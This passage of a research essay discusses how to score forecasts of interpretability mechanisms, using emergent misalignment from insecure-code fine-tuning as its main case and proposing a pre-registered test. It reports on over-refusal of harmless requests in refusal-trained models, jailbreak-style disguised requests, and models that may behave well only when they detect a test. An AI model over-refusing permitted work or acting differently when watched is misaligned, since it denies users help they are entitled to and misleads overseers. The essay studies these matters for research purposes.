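where *q* is the person's stated probability for the mechanism that researchers later found, and *b* is the probability given by forecasters who had not seen the behaviour. Lawson (2025), in *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, recommended this formula for a university weather-forecasting competition. A meteorology journal rejected the proposal, but other work on forecasting uses the same measure.

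Scoring people by the probability they gave to the right answer is simple but encourages exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, shows this with a die. Someone who honestly gives a six a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average, while someone who believes the same but reports 5% scores 0.80. A logarithmic score is "proper", meaning that the honest forecast does best on average.

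According to *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020), the logarithmic rule is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. This makes it rather harsh for claims about mechanisms. Suppose researchers establish that a character was responsible. One person had given 0.3 to the character and 0.7 to a central representation, and another had given 0.3 to the character and 0.7 to forgetting. Both get the same score, though most people would say the first came closer.

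The logarithm also sets no limit on the penalty for false certainty. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) works through forecasts of a rare level of severe weather with a historical baseline of 3.2%. If the weather occurs, a forecast of 67.5% gains 4.40 bits, while a forecast of zero would lose infinitely many. The paper therefore replaces zero with 1%, which makes the loss 1.68 bits. A minimum of 0.01% would have made it about 8.3 bits. Anyone scoring predictions that a mechanism was "definitely not" involved should therefore choose the minimum before looking at the results.

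A high score does not show that a person had special insight, because the behaviour itself may have justified most of it. If *b* equals the judges' prior, the score divides exactly into two parts:

log₂[*q* / *b*] = log₂[P(*M* | *B*) / *b*] + log₂[*q* / P(*M* | *B*)]

Suppose someone who had read about the insecure-code result gave the character account a probability of 0.5, and the baseline was 0.25. If that account turns out to be right, the person scores 1 bit. The behaviour justified 0.58 bits, and the other 0.42 came from being more confident than the behaviour warranted, which might reflect understanding or luck. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Comparing this person with others who had seen the behaviour would similarly isolate what the person added.

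The formula treats the finding as true, which is a problem when researchers still dispute it. Li and colleagues, for example, argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. In such cases, one can score the person under each possible finding and average the results. If the same person had given the central representation 0.3, they would score 0.26 bits if that account proved right. With a 70% chance that the character account is right and a 30% chance that the central one is, their expected score is

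0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.78 bits

Nobody can yet give the February 2025 guesses a proper score. None of the guesses about mechanisms that Thezvi quoted came with a probability, and the survey before publication covered behaviour rather than mechanisms, so no baseline *b* exists. Blinded judges could read each guess with the name removed and estimate the probability its author gave each mechanism. If they put Roon's remark about characters between 0.4 and 0.7, and the baseline were 0.25, his score would be between 0.68 and 1.49 bits. These figures are also invented, but a range this wide is realistic for a one-sentence remark.

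### Claude's forecast about base models

One forecast from the week of the discovery did include a probability. Thezvi listed experiments he wanted someone to run and discussed them with Claude 3.7, a chat model made by Anthropic. He reported that Claude gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. This forecast is about behaviour, not mechanism, but its outcome is relevant to Fraser's guess about reversed rules.

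Two months later, Evans said in his talk that his team had reproduced emergent misalignment in base models. If that settles the question, Claude did well. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not:

(0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Claude's gain over even odds was

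log₂(0.85 / 0.5) ≈ 0.77 bits

Metaculus would give Claude's 85% forecast a Baseline score of about +77, against a median of +17 on its yes-or-no questions as of November 2023. If the effect had not appeared, the Brier score would have been 0.7225 and Claude would have lost 1.74 bits relative to even odds. Even odds may be too easy a baseline. If informed people would have said 70%, Claude's gain over them was only 0.28 bits.

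The outcome is less clear than it looks from these figures. Evans explained that base models replied with code when asked plain questions, so his team put the questions into a format resembling the training prompts. In that format, base models gave misaligned answers more often than chat models did. Thezvi reported Claude's forecast second-hand, without saying which base model it covered, how the questions should be asked or how large the effect had to be. A judge who insisted on plain questions could therefore mark the forecast wrong. Marking it right seems fairer, because a model's alignment can't be judged if it answers every question with code, and the comparison with chat models used the same format for both.

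Support from other sources is limited. Evans called his results unpublished. Zhang and colleagues later cited a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues, but only as finding that the effect "could seem to arise" in the pretrained model. Schreiber and Goldstein's result for the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The choice of test, like the choice of judge model, can decide whether a forecast comes true. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, misbehaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception but by 13.4 on their own alignment benchmark. A forecast of "at least 20 points" would have been correct only on the deception test.

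Even a clear success would be weak evidence that Claude's forecasts are reliable. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 85% likely happen about 85% of the time. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) points out that nobody can assess this from a single forecast. If an overconfident forecaster's 85% forecasts come true only half the time, a calibrated forecaster is only 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7 times as likely to get a single such forecast right. Twenty independent forecasts distinguish the two much better, because the overconfident forecaster would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting 17 or more right.

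### Counting the misses

Thezvi called the 85% figure Claude's "most interesting prediction", which implies that there were others. His list had nine experiments, and he did not report what Claude expected from the other eight. One wrong forecast at 85% would have lost 1.74 bits, more than twice what the base-model forecast gained. The published forecast is genuine, but we can't judge from it whether Claude was good at predicting these experiments.

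People's guesses about mechanisms raise the same problem. If someone makes ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A person who later mentions only the successful guess will seem perceptive about two times in three, without knowing anything special.

Scoring every guess corrects this. Suppose the person claimed to be 50% sure of each one. The successful guess earns log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 2.32 bits. Each of the other nine loses log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits, because the person gave a 50% chance that the guess was wrong, while the baseline gave 90%. The total is about −5.3 bits. If the person had said 10% each time, they would have scored zero, which is fair for someone who knew no more than the baseline.

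The other guesses are often lost because people delete posts or only discuss their ideas with friends. A scorer can still work out how many unseen misses would cancel the known success. In this example three would be enough, so an impressive-looking gain of 2.32 bits would be fragile if the person posted often. The scorer also needs to decide in advance which posts to search, such as every post the person wrote about emergent misalignment between its discovery and the persona-feature report.

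Choosing cases by their outcome can also make good forecasters look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives two examples. If a small dealer sells ten luxury cars in a day, that is probably its best day in a decade, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. If a supermarket sells ten bottles of orange juice in a day, that is disappointing, so the forecast was probably too high. Both forecasters may have been excellent, but anyone who checks only the days with unusual sales will find that they were wrong.

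Emergent misalignment is famous partly because it was surprising. A study of only such discoveries would underestimate how well people predict what models do, while a study of posts now celebrated for their foresight would overestimate it. Researchers could avoid both errors by choosing cases with a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as including every fine-tuning experiment that a given group announced in a given year.

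### Judges who do not know the finding

Kerr raised the most serious objection to the procedure, which is that hindsight bias distorts the probabilities people reconstruct once they know the answer. Asking them for reasons would not reveal the distortion, because people make up explanations for their judgments and sincerely believe them, as *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) notes in its review of the psychology.

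Hindsight bias may help or hurt the claimant. A judge who feels that the mechanism was always likely will set its prior too high, which lowers the behaviour's credit. The same feeling may make the judge overestimate how strongly the mechanism implied the behaviour, or underestimate how strongly rival mechanisms implied it, which would raise the credit. Since the credit depends more on the likelihoods than on the priors, the bias probably makes the behaviour look more informative overall than it was, but this is a guess.

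Judges who do not know the finding can score a claim of anticipation most fairly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) offers a partial precedent from forecasting. It analyses a tournament in which participants rated the usefulness of 5,190 written rationales on a five-point scale. The raters saw each forecaster's reasoning but not the accompanying probability, so they could not simply reward forecasts that matched their own. They could also revise their own forecasts afterwards, so the questions were still open. Judging a past claim about a mechanism is harder because the answer has been published.

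For emergent misalignment, an organiser could prepare a file of papers and posts from before June 2025, in their original versions. The judges would first assign each mechanism a prior probability, then read a list of possible experimental results and estimate how probable each one was under each mechanism. The list would mix real results with plausible invented ones, much like the survey that Betley's team ran. At the end, the organiser would ask the judges whether they had recognised the case.

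The questions for medical trials in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* could also be used to classify judges who had already heard of the finding. Reviewers record "some concerns" when an assessor's knowledge might have influenced a measurement but nothing shows that it did, and a high concern when influence is highly likely. A judge who had vaguely heard that bad code makes models evil would raise some concerns, and one who had read Wang and colleagues' paper would raise a high concern. The organiser could report the results with and without the judges who raise some concerns, and leave out those who raise a high concern.

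The list of mechanisms needs the same protection. An organiser who knows about persona features will include them, may describe them more clearly than the rest, and may forget a rival that seemed promising in early 2025. It would be safer to take the list from texts written before the finding, such as Thezvi's post, or to have other blinded participants write it.

Suitable judges may be hard to find. Most people who know enough about language models to estimate these probabilities have heard of emergent misalignment, and those who haven't may know too little to give useful estimates. Researchers in neighbouring fields, such as statistics or neuroscience, could be a reasonable compromise if they had time to study the file.

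Language models are another option, since a model whose training data ended before June 2025 cannot have learned about the persona-feature report in training. But it must not be able to search the web freely. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, warns that leaked knowledge of outcomes can create an illusion of skill, although removing the suspect cases made little difference to that system's results. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested search services' date filters. One filter removed everything it dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Another let through pages dated after the cutoff, which made up 12% of its results.

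A language model judge that is cut off from the web should probably still get the same fixed file of evidence as the human judges. Without evidence to read, none of the models in *ForecastGym* did better than always answering 50%, but they improved when given evidence. The questions in *ForecastGym* were about topics such as sports results and company earnings, so language models may be better or worse at judging mechanisms.

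Blinded judges can still disagree, and an average would hide their disagreement, so it is better to publish the lowest and highest credit that their estimates allow. If the judges in the invented example had put the likelihood under the character account anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the behaviour's credit would range from −0.12 to 0.92 bits. That range includes zero, so those estimates would not justify saying that the insecure-code result had pointed to a character.

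## What would a pre-registered test of behavioural prediction look like?

It is hard to find qualified judges who haven't heard of a famous finding. A test that starts before anyone has studied a model's internals avoids this problem, because there is no finding yet for the forecasters to know. The survey that Betley's team ran before publication worked this way, but it asked forecasters only about behaviour. Researchers would have to ask about mechanisms to learn whether behaviour can predict them.

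### The design

Such a test could run as follows:

1. One team collects behavioural data on the models and freezes it by depositing the prompts, answers and scores in a public registry.
2. The organisers write a list of possible mechanisms, including "none of these", and the rules for deciding which one is right.
3. The organisers randomly split the forecasters into two groups and show the behavioural data to only one. Every forecaster gives each mechanism a probability, and the registry dates the answers.
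4. A second team, which has not seen the forecasts, receives the models' weights and takes the measurements that the rules require.
5. Judges who have not seen the forecasts apply the rules.
6. The organisers publish every forecast along with the result.

The forecasters who don't see the behavioural data are a control group. They are still told how the models were trained, because a person may be able to guess the mechanism from the training method alone. If they assign the correct mechanism a probability of 30%, and the forecasters with the data assign it 50%, the data improved the logarithmic score by log₂(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.74 bits.

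The wording of the list can reveal the behaviour to the control group, as an entry such as "one model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones" nearly does. Neutral wording helps, but the control group will usually have to know at least that the models differ on some inputs. The comparison therefore measures what the details of the behaviour add to that knowledge.

The test needs more than one question, however many people answer, because a single result would decide whether each of them was right. Someone guessing at random among four mechanisms has a 26% chance of getting at least two of four questions right, but only about a 3% chance of getting at least eight of 16.

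### Two ways to teach refusal

A good first question would be about two training methods that look equally safe on a standard test but behave differently on less familiar inputs. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) report such a pair in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They fine-tuned base versions of three open models to refuse harmful requests. Plain fine-tuning gave a model answers to imitate, and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning preceded each answer with written reasoning about whether the request was safe.

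On 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, the two copies of the model Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers at similar rates, 35.3% for the plain copy and 36.6% for the reasoning copy. But on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the plain copy refused 62.4% and the reasoning copy 24.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues detected these refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that may miscount answers that begin with reasoning. The first team should therefore check its scoring against human readers' judgments before freezing the data. It would also have to train a new model by both methods, because the internals of these copies are already public.

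The forecasters' question would be why the plain copy refuses more of the harmless requests. There are at least three plausible mechanisms:

- **Misreading:** the plain copy represents these requests as harmful, and the reasoning copy does not.
- **Stronger response:** both copies represent the requests in the same way and share a refusal direction, but the plain copy activates it more strongly.
- **Later decision:** the plain copy settles on refusing before it writes anything, whereas the reasoning copy decides while writing its reasoning.

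To test for misreading, the second team needs a measure of how harmful a copy represents a request as being. Let *m*₀ be the copy's average activation for plainly harmless requests, *m*₁ its average for plainly harmful ones, and *h* its activation for the request in question. Then

*H* = (*h* − *m*₀) · (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖²

is 0 for a typical harmless request and 1 for a typical harmful one. The team would take all the activations at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm.

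To find out whether the copies share a refusal direction, the team can steer the reasoning copy with each copy's direction in turn and calculate

*T* = (rise in refusals from the plain copy's direction) / (rise from the reasoning copy's own direction)

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers steered models with a refusal direction taken from an earlier stage of their training. The old direction still worked after every training method except one, and after that one, a direction calculated from the newly trained model also worked less well. In such a case, *T* could be close to 1 even though refusal had changed, so the rules should also require the reasoning copy's own direction to raise refusals by some minimum, such as 30 percentage points.

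The gap between the copies is 38.4 points. The rules could count a mechanism as the main cause if the measurements match its row below and the intervention closes at least half of the gap (19.2 points). The thresholds are only examples.

| Mechanism | Predicted measurements | Intervention that should close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | *H* is at least 0.3 higher in the plain copy | Lower *H* in the plain copy to the reasoning copy's level |
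| Stronger response | *H* differs by less than 0.3, and *T* is at least 0.8 | Lower the plain copy's activation along the shared refusal direction to the reasoning copy's level |
| Later decision | *H* differs by less than 0.3, and before the first word a probe predicts refusal with at least 90% accuracy in the plain copy but at most 70% in the reasoning copy | Stop the reasoning copy's answer from drawing on its written reasoning |
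| None of these | No other row passes | None |

Suppose a forecaster assigns misreading a 60% probability. The second team finds that *H* is 0.5 higher in the plain copy, but lowering it closes only 6 points of the gap. This is a miss because, although the plain copy represents the requests as more harmful, that is not the main reason it refuses them. Without a rule written beforehand, the forecaster could point to the difference in *H* and claim to have been right.

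If "stronger response" and "later decision" both pass, the rule could be to choose whichever closes more of the gap, or to leave the question unresolved if they are within 5 points of each other. Results can vary between training runs, so the first team should train each copy about five times, and the same mechanism should be chosen in at least four of the five pairs.

Hu and colleagues recommend predicting both what an intervention will change and what it will leave relatively unaffected. For example, lowering *H* should not worsen the plain copy's answers to ordinary questions. They also warn that the results of some interventions depend on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect, so the rules have to specify those choices too.

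The measurements Nguyen and colleagues published would not have answered this question. In all three models, the refusal direction from reasoning-augmented training differed more from the directions produced by plain fine-tuning and by training on pairs of better and worse answers than those two differed from each other. In Qwen3-8B, the separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked in layers 22 to 30 after plain fine-tuning, but rose gradually after reasoning-augmented training. These results are good evidence that reasoning-augmented training changed how the model computes refusal, but they don't show why the model refuses fewer harmless requests. The gradual rise might fit a later decision or an explanation not on the list.

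Some hypotheses about refusal need a separate question. Labunets argues that repetitive refusals in the training data produce changes in activations with a low stable rank. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of changes,

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

which is 1 if all the changes lie along one direction. On this account, a low stable rank also means that removing a single direction disables refusal more effectively. Forecasters could predict which copy has the lower stable rank, but the answer wouldn't explain the gap in harmless refusals.

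### Registering the forecasts

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) register their studies in advance. It found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a registration of their own. It suggested questions for each type of study. Someone planning an experiment would state the hypothesis, data, settings and analysis, and someone planning to study a system's errors would state which errors they expect. Websites such as the Open Science Framework record the date of a registration, and the registration can stay private until the work is finished.

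They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This would suit a forecasting test, since a finding that behaviour gave no information about the mechanism is useful but might otherwise go unpublished.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents objections in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objection is that researchers can look at the data first and then register only the hypothesis that worked. This is a serious problem for open models, because anyone can download the weights and run a quick steering experiment before making a forecast. The organisers can prevent it by training new copies and withholding the weights until all forecasts are in.

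Another objection is that people who have publicly committed to a hypothesis will interpret the results in its favour. The design reduces this risk by keeping the forecasters away from the measurements. Søgaard and colleagues also worry that registering an idea early could discourage others from pursuing it, but forecasts kept private until the end would not.

They conclude that the field should require registration only for confirmatory work where a false positive would be very harmful, and should let researchers relabel a study as exploratory. This would probably exempt most interpretability papers. A claim that behavioural tests can replace internal ones in a safety case seems a good candidate for registration, since people might deploy a dangerous model if the claim were wrong.

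Rubin's argument that open data can make registration unnecessary doesn't apply to the forecasts, because other researchers can't repeat a forecast once they know the result. After that, they can repeat only the second team's measurements.

### A registered prediction that failed

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) shows that a registered prediction can be useful even when it fails. Fukushima predicted the behaviour of groups of language models, not a mechanism inside one. In each group, 32 copies of a small model exchanged messages about whether a claim was true. Using measurements on single copies, Fukushima predicted that a group could no longer settle on the wrong answer once each copy read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 copies' messages.

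In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time under every combination of settings. Even when 24 of the 32 copies started out correct, it won only 28% to 45% of the time. The main reason was that the wording of a claim affected the model's answer before the model had read any messages. Fukushima had measured this effect on one set of claims, but it was different for the claims in the experiment.

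The test for success was also flawed. The theory described where groups would end up eventually, but the runs lasted only eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds using the theory's own assumptions, groups near the predicted threshold failed the test, so even a correct theory would have failed there. Organisers can catch such errors by applying their rules to simulated results before registration.

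A second registered prediction distinguished between three explanations for the effect of wording. The copies might tend to agree with whatever a claim asserts, favour false content, or follow what they already know. Fukushima tested true claims, as well as false claims reworded to deny what they had originally asserted. Only the first explanation predicted that groups would agree with the claim in both cases, and they did. A list of rival mechanisms should make this sort of comparison possible.

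Fukushima saved each prediction in a file before collecting the relevant data, and recorded the file's date and its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the code. Fukushima describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry", and they are weak evidence of timing because an author could set a computer's clock back. An author could also save several predictions and show only the successful one. There is no sign that Fukushima did either, and Fukushima reported that the main prediction failed, which suggests the records are honest.

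Depositing a hash of the prediction file with an outside registry would show that the file existed by the deposit date, but it would not reveal other predictions deposited elsewhere. Publishing the list of forecasters before the deadline, and every forecast afterwards, would make it harder to hide failed predictions.

### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and its fellows programme ran a large, related forecasting test. They judged explanations of a model's behaviour by whether the explanations help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviours in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts and investigates them by editing the prompts.

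CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An AI agent then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30, so the original names probably caused it.

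Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour in Gemma by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because they came from edits that the agent had chosen to test.

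Another AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation transcript. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes them in words). Each score below is the probability that the agent rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

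| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely said how the two were related. In a sample of 479 claims where the edit did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal connection for only three.

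The agents were predicting behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. The result therefore doesn't show that behaviour reveals mechanisms as well as activations do. An agent can correctly predict the effect of renaming "max" and "min" without any information about how Gemma processes the names.

The test also excluded steering and other interventions, because they could have come close to revealing the answer. Mechanistic findings usually depend on interventions, so the result applies to reading activations and not to interpretability as a whole. In a comment, the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* calls the result a negative update on the tools, and adds that the test was bound to suit behavioural methods because prompt edits had supplied all the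 answers. Interpretability may be more useful where a behavioural test is hard to build, for instance when a model might be behaving well only because it has detected signs of a test.

In their summary for Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also note that most of the case studies in Anthropic's safety reports don't compare the tools with just reading the transcript. The control group in a mechanism-forecasting test would provide a similar comparison for behavioural data.

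An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing inference from behaviour to mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours whose causes an earlier team, including three of the same researchers, had found with a natural-language autoencoder. In one, a model writing a rhyming couplet had already represented a possible final word by the end of the first line. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked each model for five hypotheses, ten times per behaviour. Both models included the published cause among their first three hypotheses in at least 60% of the attempts for every behaviour.

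This suggests that behaviour can be enough to put the right mechanism on a short list. But there were only four cases, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced what they included. Both models' training data ended before the paper reporting the causes appeared, but the models could have learned about similar mechanisms from earlier work. They also didn't have to say how confident they were in each hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, and conclude that telling hypotheses apart is an important skill to improve. Asking models to assign probabilities to a fixed list of hypotheses would test that skill directly.

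### Costs and limits

Each CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the language model that ran it, and a run of 1,736 cost about $3,300. The investigations were cheap because the system could check each answer by running another prompt. A question about refusal would require several training runs, a team of interpretability researchers and independent judges. Organisers could probably afford dozens of such questions at most, so the test could detect a large benefit from behavioural data but could easily miss a small one.

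Researchers can't pre-register a hypothesis they haven't thought of. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who said their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time." Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million dictionary entries, and nobody could have listed each one as a separate hypothesis. But after they found the toxic persona in GPT-4o, they or others could have registered a prediction about what the same search would find in a different model.

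The right mechanism may also be missing from the list. Forecasters who give "none of these" a high probability should be able to describe an unlisted mechanism, and the organisers should publish these descriptions unedited. If "none of these" is often correct, the forecasts provide little information about particular mechanisms, but the organisers learn that people were not considering the right ones.

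Many questions will have no clear answer, and dropping them would bias the results towards simple mechanisms. Karvonen and colleagues began with 4,433 claims about Gemma and kept 1,294, partly because they wanted reproducible behaviours with concrete causes. Their conclusion was the same without the filters. But more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, so clear questions may be hardest to find for the models that people most want to understand. The organisers should at least report how many questions they dropped and what forecasters predicted for them.

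Models with planted mechanisms would give the judges a known answer, but they may be too easy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same kinds of tools have worked well on models that researchers trained to hide a quirk, such as a secret word. The quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviours are usually in the prompt already, so they don't stand out.

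A developer who plants a behaviour in a model, such as hiding a secret word, knows what the model will do but not necessarily how. To know the computation in advance, researchers would have to set the weights by hand or use networks as small as those that do modular addition. Such networks are too simple to show how well people can forecast mechanisms in a chat model, but organisers could use them to test the judges' rules. If the rules picked the wrong algorithm in a network the organisers had built, the organisers could fix them before anyone made a real forecast.
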